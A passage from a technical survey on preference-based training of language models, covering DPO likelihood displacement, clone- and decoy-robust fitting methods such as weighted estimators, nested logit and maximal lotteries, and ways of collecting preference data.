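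$$\text{chosen: } \lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^- , \qquad \text{rejected: } g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^-\rVert^2 .$$

If the responses have nothing in common, $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is zero, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If they are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. With $g^+ = (2, 0)$ and $g^- = (3, 1)$, the product is 6, and the changes are $4 - 6 = -2$ for the chosen response and $6 - 10 = -4$ for the rejected one. The gap widens by 2, so the loss falls.

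By this reasoning, identical responses are harmless, since $g^+$ and $g^-$ are equal and the step is zero. The chosen response's probability falls when $g^+$ and $g^-$ point in similar directions and $g^-$ is larger, which may be simply because the rejected response is longer. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning performance declined after training that preferred short solutions to long ones, and attributes the decline to chosen and rejected probabilities moving together. In one of its examples, the two solutions use the same algebra throughout.

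### Where the probability goes

Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes the chosen response less likely, other responses gain what it loses. This is harmless if those responses are about as good, but they may mean the opposite of the chosen one. Razin and colleagues showed this by training models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were single words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39.

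In the model's last layer, each word has a vector, and a word's probability depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. Razin and colleagues prove that during such training, other words gain probability according to how closely their vectors align with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" presumably share a component that stands for disagreement. Subtracting one from the other removes most of that component, and what remains may have little to do with disagreement, so training can make "Yes" more likely.

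*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes work on another explanation, a "squeezing effect" in which DPO moves probability from nearly every response to the one the model is already most confident in. Displacement can also come from other pairs in the dataset. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, as intended. With many pairs, training on one also changed the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs, which could make a preferred response less likely. The single-prompt results show that displacement can occur without this interference, though more data can make it worse.

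### Similar wording is a poor warning sign

Pal and co-authors, who had reported displacement earlier in 2024, linked it to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other. If edit distance fully explained displacement, developers could find the harmful pairs by comparing texts. Razin and colleagues tested the link by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, sorted by different measures of similarity. Edit distance did not predict which groups led to displacement.

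A measure based on the model's internal representations did. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the words of each response, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\!\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2 .$$

The score has the same form as the condition under which the chosen response's probability falls. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Two answers that look nearly identical to a reader can therefore cause much less displacement than two answers with different wording.

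The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most prompts in an unsafe set, sampled two responses to each prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model decided which was better. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, also caused the drop.

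### Remedies for displacement

Pal and co-authors proposed a variant called DPO-Positive, which penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability. As *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) writes it, the penalty is

$$\alpha \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^+\mid x)}\right),$$

with $\alpha$ between 5 and 500, and the loss subtracts it from the usual lead of the chosen response over the rejected one. If the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 5, ordinary DPO counts a lead of 3. With $\alpha = 5$, the lead becomes $3 - 10 = -7$, so the model can no longer improve the loss by letting both fall. Other developers add a term that trains the model directly on the chosen responses.

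Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but that removing the harmful pairs worked better. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose well above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a lot, and the test used two small models and one narrow task, so it isn't clear how much a developer would need to remove from a general dataset. Training on responses from a varied set of models avoided displacement without any filter.

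Later work mostly changes the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* controls the gradient to stop probabilities from collapsing, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the measure of distance from the reference model. Displacement is common (the second paper lists 11 papers reporting it), but most of it may be harmless. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved models on many general tasks, where the answers that gain probability are often as good as the ones that lose it.

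## Fitting methods that resist duplicates

Developers often have to work with labels they have already collected. Several fitting methods reduce the distortion that near-duplicate responses cause in those labels. One gives responses with many near-duplicates less weight in the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Some use a model in which similar responses can appeal to the same people, and others train the language model on pairwise win rates without fitting scores.

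### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues keep one score per response but weight each response by how different it is from the rest of the pool. Their method treats every possible response as a point in a space. For text, the coordinates can come from an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The weight $w(x)$ of a response is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool, so the weights add up to one. The loss becomes

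$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r_x - r_y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\, r_x^2 .$$

If the responses are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and this is the ordinary fit, apart from the strength of the penalty.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a unit square, then add a copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1). The last column below shows the same calculation for a closer copy.

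| Response | No copy | Copy at (0.9, 1) | Copy at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 | 0.371 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.249 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Copy | – | 0.395 | 0.377 |

The copy gets nearly all the weight because the original is in a corner, where only a thin strip of the square is closer to it than to the copy. This uneven split matters little because annotators value the two almost equally. The other scores depend on the pair's combined weight, which rises from 0.375 to 0.420 with the first copy but only to 0.380 with the closer one.

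### Why the weighted fit is robust

Setting the slopes of the weighted loss to zero, as for the ordinary fit, gives

$$\sum_y w(y)\,p(x \succ y) = \lambda r_x + \sum_y w(y)\,\sigma(r_x - r_y)$$

for every response $x$. The left side is a weighted average win rate, and the fitted scores rank responses in that order.

When a close copy of one response is added, the two share roughly the weight that the original had, and other responses do about equally well against both. Each side of the equation would therefore change only slightly if the scores stayed the same. If the scores do move, the response whose score rises most is predicted to beat every other response at least as often as before, so $\lambda$ times its rise can't exceed the small changes elsewhere in the equation. The same reasoning limits the largest fall. The copy's score must be close to the original's because their weighted win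 rates are almost equal.

The published proof is longer and depends on the curvature of the loss. It divides by the smallest weight in the original pool, although adding a copy can shrink a weight almost to zero, as at (1, 1). That step looks incomplete, but the shorter argument doesn't use it.

The theorem guarantees that the scores change only slightly, but a slight change can still reverse a narrow lead. If the responses from the 100-voter electorate are placed on the square with B at (0, 0), A at (1, 0) and C at (1, 1), A leads B only while C's total weight is below 40%. Without a copy, C has 37.5% and A leads. The copy at (0.9, 1) raises C's total to 42% and puts B ahead. With the copy at (0.99, 1) instead, A still leads.

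Merging duplicates before training would be simpler, and it works for exact copies. Merging near-copies requires a cutoff, and a response just outside the cutoff still counts in full. The weights avoid this sudden change, though other choices of weights are possible. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out general requirements for such weights (symmetry, continuity and resistance to clones) and proposes a way to construct them in Euclidean space. The intended uses include benchmarks that contain several similar tasks.

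### The Paris experiment with weights

In the Paris experiment, adding restaurants as a near-clone of food moved the highest average reward from romance to art. When Procaccia and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the weighted loss, the average rewards for romance, art and food stayed roughly the same with or without restaurants in the dataset. The theory predicts this if food and restaurants share the weight that food had alone.

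They estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points in the response space and finding the response nearest to each. The space was a unit cube with up to 1,500 dimensions, one for each component they kept from the embeddings. As a check, they repeated the experiment with a space closer to the observed responses, in which each coordinate was within a factor of two of the same coordinate in some response. Romance again came first with both datasets.

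The result is encouraging, but it comes from one prompt and one pair of datasets. The cube is also a strange model of possible answers. If it runs from 0 to 1 along 1,500 axes, a typical random point is about 22 units from the origin, whereas OpenAI's embeddings have length 1. All the responses are then almost equally far from the point, so small differences unrelated to duplication could determine which is nearest. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers.

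The choice of space matters even when there are no copies. In the electorate, B leads whenever the region around C covers more than 40% of the space, and the annotators' preferences don't determine how large that region should be. Halpern and colleagues write in their survey that the method replaces the task of detecting duplicates with that of deciding when responses count as close.

It also relies on similar responses having similar value. If an embedding placed a good answer next to a bad one with similar wording, the two would share weight as if they were copies and the theorem would no longer apply, although the fit could still give the bad answer its own low score.

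The theorem also assumes the data have enough comparisons to establish the win share of every pair in the pool. In the Paris data, as in much real preference data, each response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one alternative, though some clusters might still be near-duplicates. If each prompt has only two responses, weighting them within the prompt can't change which one wins. The developer would have to compare responses across prompts, using a distance that also covers prompts. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar guarantees in that case but have not proved them.

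### What three-way choices add

A developer could try to use people's choices, rather than a measure of distance between texts, to learn which responses appeal to the same annotators. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the correlated probit model, in which the values an annotator places on the responses come from a multivariate normal distribution. The distribution's means represent how much people like each response on average, and its correlations represent which responses the same people tend to like.

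They prove that pairwise data can't determine the correlations, however many labels a developer collects. Counting parameters makes this plausible. A pool of $n$ responses gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise win rates, but even after removing everything that never affects a choice, the model has $n-2$ more free parameters than there are win rates.

In the simplest case, all the responses have the same mean. Every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, but choices among three responses depend on the correlations. Suppose A, A′ and B have equal means and variances, and B is uncorrelated with the other two. If A and A′ are also uncorrelated, B wins a third of the three-way choices. If their correlation is 0.9, B wins 45%, and as they approach perfect duplicates, its share approaches 50%.

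The proof combines three-way choices with pairwise ones, using the identity

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three}).$$

This gives the probability of every complete ranking of three responses, and those probabilities determine the means and correlations. For a larger pool, overlapping sets of three can be combined into the full model. Best-of-three choices alone would not be enough in a pool of three, because they supply only two independent numbers and the model has four free parameters.

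Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an estimation method whose sample requirement is proportional to $n^2$, which is close to the best possible. But their guarantee requires every ranking of any three responses to have probability at least $\gamma$, and the required number of samples grows as $\gamma^{-24}$. This seriously limits the guarantee for near-duplicates, since people rarely rank B between A and A′. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, each of the two rankings with B in the middle has a probability of only 5%, which makes $\gamma^{-24}$ larger than $10^{31}$. The method may need far fewer samples in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for close copies and doesn't cover perfect ones.

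In the experiments, each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items that person preferred. The logit in the table is the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from three-way choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means, strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated, random means and correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
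| Sushi, with every item ranked | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Three-way choices clearly improve a correlated model, but on real data that model predicts little better than the logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in average popularity, which the logit already captures.

The correlations can still improve a decision. The logit model's best two-item sushi menu is fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The probit model fitted to three-way choices replaces fatty tuna with sea urchin, which appeals to different people. It also estimates a correlation of 0.57 between the two *Kill Bill* films.

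None of these experiments used answers from a language model. Under the correlated probit, the response with the higher mean always wins more than half of the votes, so it can't reproduce the 100-voter electorate, where A beats B, B beats C, and A only ties with C. Copies could therefore still affect a fit to such data.

### Nested logit corrections

The nested logit needs less data because the developer decides in advance which responses belong together. Suppose A and A′ form a group and B is on its own. The probability of choosing B is

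$$P(B) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + \left(e^{r_A/\lambda} + e^{r_{A'}/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}} ,$$

where $\lambda$ now measures how distinct the grouped responses are, from 0 for perfect duplicates to 1 for Luce's rule.

In the vote-splitting example, A and A′ each receive 30 votes and B receives 40, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer both short answers to B. The fitted lead of A over B is $\ln 1.5 - \lambda \ln 2$. With $\lambda = 0$ it is 0.41, which matches the two-way vote. With $\lambda = 0.9$, B leads by 0.22, hardly better than the 0.29 under Luce's rule. The correction puts A ahead only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.58. These three-way votes aren't enough to estimate $\lambda$, but adding two-way votes between A and B would make that possible.

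When there are only two responses and both come from one group, the nested logit reduces to the decisiveness multiplier. Bakshi and colleagues tested this form on held-out Arena votes, adding a tie parameter for each of the three relationships between models. The correction outperformed more flexible models that inferred the unusual pairs from the votes alone, but it improved only slightly on plain Bradley–Terry with ties, reducing the average log loss per vote by 0.00096 from about 1.05. The tie parameters alone accounted for 0.00091 of that reduction.

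The decisiveness parameters improved the predicted odds between related models, reducing the amount by which the log-odds were too close to even from about 9% to about 4%. It is less clear that a developer could estimate the correction once and reuse it. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers from the 2024 votes and applied them unchanged to the 2025 data, predictions of which related model would win improved by 0.00014, with an interval from −0.00292 to 0.00168. The old multipliers also made the odds somewhat too extreme.

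Their experiment with AI judges also suggests that estimates from pairs may not hold for larger choice sets. For three of the four judges, $\lambda$ estimated from two-way choices predicted three-way choices worse than Luce's rule did. A developer who wants to correct for vote splitting should therefore estimate $\lambda$ from choices among three or more responses.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

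Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids the problem of fitting one score per response. It begins with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Because the model sees both responses, its log-odds don't have to add up from pair to pair. Training then looks for a language model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

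$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') ,$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For one prompt, a finite pool and no penalty for departing from a reference model, the solution is a maximal lottery, as Halpern and colleagues explain. It is the best strategy in a game where two players each choose a response and the payoff is the margin between them.

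An exact copy x′ of a response x has the same margin as x against every other response, and the two tie with each other. Moving probability from x to x′ therefore doesn't change the lottery's expected margin against any response. A lottery over the larger pool is maximal exactly when adding the probabilities of x and x′ gives a maximal lottery over the original pool. The two copies together get the probability x would have had alone, and they can split it in any way.

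In the cycle of a, b and c from the failure proof, adding a copy of c puts b first in the Bradley–Terry fit. The maximal lottery gives about 42% each to a and c and 15% to b, and adding a copy of c splits c's 42% between the two copies.

Near-copies are harder to handle because, as Halpern and colleagues note, they can change the lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose one response beats every rival and so has all the probability. If someone adds a rewording that 51% of annotators prefer to the original, and that also beats every other response, all the probability moves to the rewording. This is probably harmless, because the two are almost equally good. The pair's total probability is more stable. A close enough copy changes it only slightly if the original lottery is the only maximal one, but ties in the original contest can allow larger jumps.

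Developers can't list every response an open-ended language model could give and solve the game, so they use self-play. At each step, the model produces several responses, and each receives a reward equal to its average probability of beating the others. This is again an average win rate, but it is measured against the model's current responses, so the pool changes during training.

Nash learning also has a guarantee about average satisfaction, or welfare. If each annotator makes one comparison and follows a Bradley–Terry model, every method can lose welfare in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case welfare ratio when choices closely follow people's values. The ratio for standard reward learning without a penalty can be at least twice as bad. But a maximal lottery follows majorities, so it can give all the probability to a response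 that 51% prefer, even if the other 49% strongly dislike it.

Nash learning's resistance to clones doesn't repair vote splitting in the labels. If the developer in the vote-splitting example pairs each favourite with the other responses, a preference model trained on those pairs will predict that B beats both short answers, and the maximal lottery will always choose B. Nash learning would need two-way labels or full rankings to recover the 60-vote majority for a short answer.

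### Favourite colours and the claim about irrelevant alternatives

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the approach by training Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to name a favourite colour. They simulated populations and drew 2,048 comparisons from each. They trained one copy of the model with a standard reward model and another by self-play.

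In one population, two people in five ranked red first, green second and blue third, and the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red has the highest Borda score (7, against 6 for blue and 2 for green). Standard training produced red almost every time, while self-play produced blue. When the researchers removed green, both methods produced blue.

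Everyone in this population ranks green immediately below red, so red and green are clones in the voting sense. Green is an inferior copy that raises red's average win rate, as B′ did for B in the Borda election. The experiment therefore tests independence of clones as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a population whose preferences form a cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, whereas standard training settled on green.

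The results show that self-play can find the right lottery in a very simple case, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on real text. The self-play model looked up win shares in the dataset instead of using a learned preference model. The researchers also filled 10% of each batch with an even mix of the three colour words to help training. With long answers, an error in the preference model could matter more than the choice of voting rule.

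Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives, which is true only in a particular sense. They cite a result by Brandl and Brandt about how a group ranks lotteries. If individuals' preferences between lotteries meet certain mathematical conditions, the group's ranking of two lotteries over options a and b depends only on how individuals rank lotteries over a and b. The probabilities that the maximal lottery gives to a and b can still depend on other options.

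Maximal lotteries violate Luce's rule in the cycle of a, b and c. If only a and b are available, a gets all the probability because 64% of people prefer it. Adding c changes the odds between them, with a getting 42% and b getting 15%. If c were available but everyone ranked it last, a would still get all the probability. Moving c up in people's rankings changes that result without changing anyone's view of a and b, so maximal lotteries also fail independence as the main text of the Jackpot paper defines it, in terms of the option chosen. The colour experiment avoids this problem because blue wins a majority against each rival whether or not green is available.

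### Ratings that ignore exact copies

A lottery gives the probability of choosing each option, but developers also want ratings, particularly when they compare models. Nash averaging rates each option by its average payoff against a maximal lottery. If there are several maximal lotteries, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. Exact copies don't affect the ratings because they don't change the lottery's overall strength.

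Nash averaging works only for contests between two sides with opposite interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends clone-invariant ratings to games with any number of players. The method considers joint plans under which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from switching from the plan to that strategy, so no rating is above zero. The method finds a plan that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeats this for the rest. Copying a strategy only adds a condition identical to an existing one, so the ratings don't change.

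Marris and colleagues applied this method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses a task that separates them. In the August 2024 data, four models with different strengths tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding an exact copy of a task on which one model excels would not raise that model's rating, so people could not inflate a model's score on an open leaderboard by submitting the same favourable prompt many times.

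The guarantee covers exact copies, and the work rates models and game strategies rather than responses for training. The ratings would also be awkward to use as a reward. In the cycle of a, b and c, every response breaks even against the maximal lottery, so all three have the same rating. Equal ratings are reasonable for a cycle, but training on them would not push the model to favor any of the three responses or to produce them in the lottery's proportions.

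### Labels that a decoy has changed

Robustness to clones does not by itself correct labels that a decoy has changed. In the invented example, 100 annotators split evenly between A and B. When they also see E, a worse version of B, between 57 and 60 of them rank B above A. The weighted estimator can reduce the extra credit that B gets for beating E, but the labels comparing A and B still favour B. A maximal lottery makes the error larger because B now beats every rival and so gets all the probability.

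The correlated probit can't represent the change because it assumes that each person's values stay the same whatever else is on the screen. It therefore satisfies regularity, which means that adding E can never increase B's share of the votes. The same is true of the nested logit when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Fitting either model to these labels would raise the estimate of how much people like B to account for its extra votes.

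The table summarizes what each method can do about the four problems.

| Method | Duplicates in the pool | Vote splitting | Odds between near-identical responses | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimator | Yes, with a suitable distance and response space | No | No, but gives such pairs less weight | No |
| Correlated probit with three-way choices | Only if the model fits the population | Yes, if the model fits | Yes, if the model fits | No |
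| Nested logit | Only if the model fits the population | Yes, with the right groups and $\lambda$ | Yes, but with small measured gains | No |
| Maximal lotteries and Nash learning | Yes for exact copies; near-copies can shift probability | No, if the labels record only favourites | Yes, if the preference model is accurate | No |
| Deviation ratings | Yes for exact copies | No | Uses each pair's result directly, but gives no predicted odds | No |

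## Collecting data that limits clone and decoy effects

Fitting methods can reduce the influence of near-duplicates on existing labels, but they can't recover what an annotator would have chosen without a decoy on the screen. Data collectors can prevent some of these problems, starting with which responses they generate. To test several ways of varying responses and selecting pairs, developers have trained models on the resulting data, but most of the other measures in this section are supported only by theory.

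### Sampling varied responses

The simplest way to avoid clones is to generate responses that differ. For its early reward models, Alibaba's Qwen team generated responses using models of several sizes and several sampling methods. It did so because varied responses make annotation easier and improve the reward model, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). For image prompts, Meta's annotators compared outputs from two different models, drawn from a pool the company updated weekly, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

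Adding models may not add much variety, however. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models to the same everyday prompts. They placed answers on two scales from research on cultural values, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's preferences covered both scales, but nearly all the models' English answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, they included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that favoured survival values 30% of the time. More random sampling did not reliably help.

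Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply, which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

They also tested whether the change helped training. An AI judge labelled responses to prompts from the PRISM dataset according to one chosen value, and the researchers trained Llama models on the labels. Models trained on independently sampled responses, even PRISM's original responses from 21 models, beat their starting versions on that value little more often than chance. Models trained on varied responses from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that models can't learn a preference from responses that never express it. But the same judge labelled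 the data and scored the results, and the researchers did not measure how much of the gain came from having fewer near-duplicates.

Deliberate variety can also create a context effect. In the survey, people saw two answers with opposite values, a balanced answer and a default answer from Llama. Their average scores clustered around "balanced", which may partly reflect a compromise effect, since the balanced answer always fell between the two opposing ones.

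### Choosing which responses to compare

A collector with a large pool must also decide which pairs to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* compared nine selection rules on the same prompts. The table shows four of them, with their gains in average benchmark score after DPO (starting from 0.506) and on a reward-model benchmark (starting from 0.290).

| Pair selected | Gain after DPO | Gain for a reward model |
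|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two that are both likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| The two with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Comparing two strong answers did worse than choosing at random, while comparing a strong answer with a weak one did well on both measures. Always using the same two models worked for DPO but not for the reward model, which the developers attribute to a lack of diversity. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports poor results from a dataset whose responses all came from Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 0.6B.

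The reason wide gaps help is less clear. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports no gain from using better models to generate responses, but a gain from deliberately making the rejected response worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and the quality of the rejected one much less. Quality alone can't explain the results in the table, because the rule that compared two strong answers found good responses but still did worse than random selection.

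Choosing pairs with wide quality gaps probably removes many near-identical pairs, though these studies don't show how much that contributes to their results. It also adds deliberately bad responses to the pool. These can't act as decoys within a single comparison if annotators see only two responses at a time, but a collector who reuses the pool for larger choice sets should leave them out. That advice follows from theory and has not been tested directly.

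### Finding near-duplicates

Developers usually look for duplicates by matching text or comparing embeddings. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that offers exact matching, embeddings and MinHash, which quickly estimates how many short strings two texts share. The MinHash filter defaults to strings of three characters and a similarity threshold of 0.85. For preference pairs, the toolkit's exact matching compares the prompt and both responses together, so, like the filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it finds repeated records but not repeated responses within a pool.

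A text filter applied to individual responses can miss near-copies and flag answers that differ in substance. The egg answers A and A′ differ only in "cool" and "chill". They share 41 of their 49 distinct three-character strings, counting spaces and punctuation. Their similarity is therefore 0.84, and a filter with a threshold of 0.85 would keep both. If "ten minutes" in A becomes "two minutes", the new answer shares 41 of 48 strings with A, a similarity of 0.854. The filter would treat the new answer as a copy, although following it would ruin the egg.

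Embeddings are better at catching synonyms, but the right similarity threshold depends on the texts. *RMGAP* (2026) grouped prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 and kept one from each group. Responses to the same prompt share a subject, so that threshold could discard answers that differ in important ways.

The way a collector combines similarities also matters. *What to Edit Next* (2026), a paper on suggesting image edits, points out that an average can hide a single pair of duplicates. If two of six answers are identical, with a similarity of 1, and the other 14 pairs each have a similarity of 0.3, the average is only 0.35. Checking the most similar pair would reveal the duplicate.

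ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering responses by edit distance, similarity of meaning and length before human annotators see them. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) starts with 20 responses that a general reward model scores about equally, sorts their embeddings into four clusters and picks one response from each. This second method could reduce both clone and decoy effects, because the selected responses differ from each other and none should be much worse than the rest.

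Evidence that removing near-duplicates improves the trained model is hard to find. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared reward models trained on pairs whose similarity was below 0.8 to models trained on random samples, and warned that such measures may not be useful for reward models with billions of parameters. Razin and colleagues found that text similarity also poorly predicted which pairs cause likelihood displacement in DPO.

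### Removing copies or keeping them

Removing near-duplicates from the pool stops them from counting several times, but it also discards the comparisons between them, which can be the most informative labels about small details. A and D are both short egg answers that differ mainly in that D leaves out the cold water. A preference for A over D is therefore better evidence about the cold water than a preference for B over D, which might also reflect B's length or explanation.

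The alternative is to keep the copies and give them less weight. In the 100-voter electorate, adding C′ put B ahead of A. If C and C′ each count half in comparisons with A and B, the totals return to their original values:

$$\text{A}: 0.60 + \tfrac12(0.50) + \tfrac12(0.50) = 1.10, \qquad \text{B}: 0.40 + \tfrac12(0.65) + \tfrac12(0.65) = 1.05 .$$

A ranks first again, and the comparison between C and C′ stays in the data. This is a simple form of the weighted estimator. Procaccia and colleagues note that with the standard fit, developers may have to check each new response against the existing dataset. Weighting also requires measuring similarity, but a mistake in that measurement does less harm because the collector hasn't deleted anything. The benefit for real training data is so far mostly theoretical.

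Limiting how often each response appears is easier but doesn't solve the problem. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) lets each unique response appear in at most two pairs, to prevent overfitting. Three near-duplicates count as three responses, so together they could still appear six times.

Developers disagree about whether to keep close comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" labels, because the "slightly better" ones were less consistent. The developers of the speech dataset in the *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025) used a stricter filter. Annotators rated 20 responses on a five-point scale, and only pairs whose ratings differed by more than three points were kept, which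 with whole-number ratings means a five against a one. In *ToolRM* (2025), by contrast, the reward model developers deliberately included everything from weak to strong preferences.

Keeping only pairs with large differences gives cleaner labels, but the reward model then has to extrapolate to how people judge small ones. This matters when most new responses come from the same model and differ only slightly.

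### The value of direct comparisons

Other comparisons can't always replace direct ones between similar responses. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a developer estimating how often a new version of a model beats the old one. They generated votes from the decisiveness model they had fitted to the 2024 Arena data, using 66 pairs of model versions or sizes, with 400 runs per pair. The table shows the typical error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

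| Votes, excluding ties | New model against unrelated models | Same votes, corrected for decisiveness | New model against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes reduce the error to three points. With indirect votes and the plain Bradley–Terry model, collecting more votes never brings the error much below 2.5 points because the predicted odds stay too close to even.

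The corrected column is optimistic because the simulation treats the decisiveness multiplier as known, but multipliers estimated from older votes did not clearly improve predictions for newer models. The simulation also leaves out ties. If 44% of votes are ties, as in Arena comparisons between versions, collecting 260 decisive votes takes about 460 comparisons. Because the simulation uses the fitted model, its results show what the model implies for a voting budget but are not new evidence that the model is right.

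### How many answers to show

Showing two answers at a time avoids both vote splitting and simultaneous decoys. Recent projects differ widely:

| Project | Responses in one judgement | How the judge responds |
|---|---|---|
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 1 | Scores four qualities |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 2 | Says which is better and by how much |
| *TaP* | 2 | Chooses one, then judges again with the positions swapped |
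| Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues | 4 | Chooses a favourite |
| *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* | Several | Compares them on a five-point scale |

Comparing every pair of responses takes many judgements. *TaP* has ten pairs per prompt, and at least five AI judges compare each pair in both orders, which makes at least 100 judgements per prompt. The study of personal preferences uses fewer by running a knockout contest, in which GPT-4 finds the best of four responses in three comparisons. However, this leaves three of the six possible pairs unlabelled.

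Scoring responses separately also avoids direct influence from a decoy, and the number of judgements grows only in proportion to the number of responses. However, two nearly identical answers may receive the same score even if a judge who saw them together would clearly prefer one.

Community Alignment is more exposed to vote splitting and decoys because annotators choose one favourite from four responses. Negatively correlated sampling should reduce vote splitting, but it doesn't rule out attraction or compromise effects. The dataset could be useful for studying these effects because it has 233,319 comparisons and at least ten annotators for 2,582 of its prompts.

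Avoiding context effects conflicts with learning which responses appeal to the same people. Learning those correlations requires three-way choices as well as pairs, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved. A reasonable compromise is to label most responses in pairs and use three-way sets for a random sample. Asking for a full ranking in those sets would also preserve the comparisons that vote splitting hides. Theory supports this mixture, but no developer appears to have tested whether it produces a better model.

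### Randomization, ties and records

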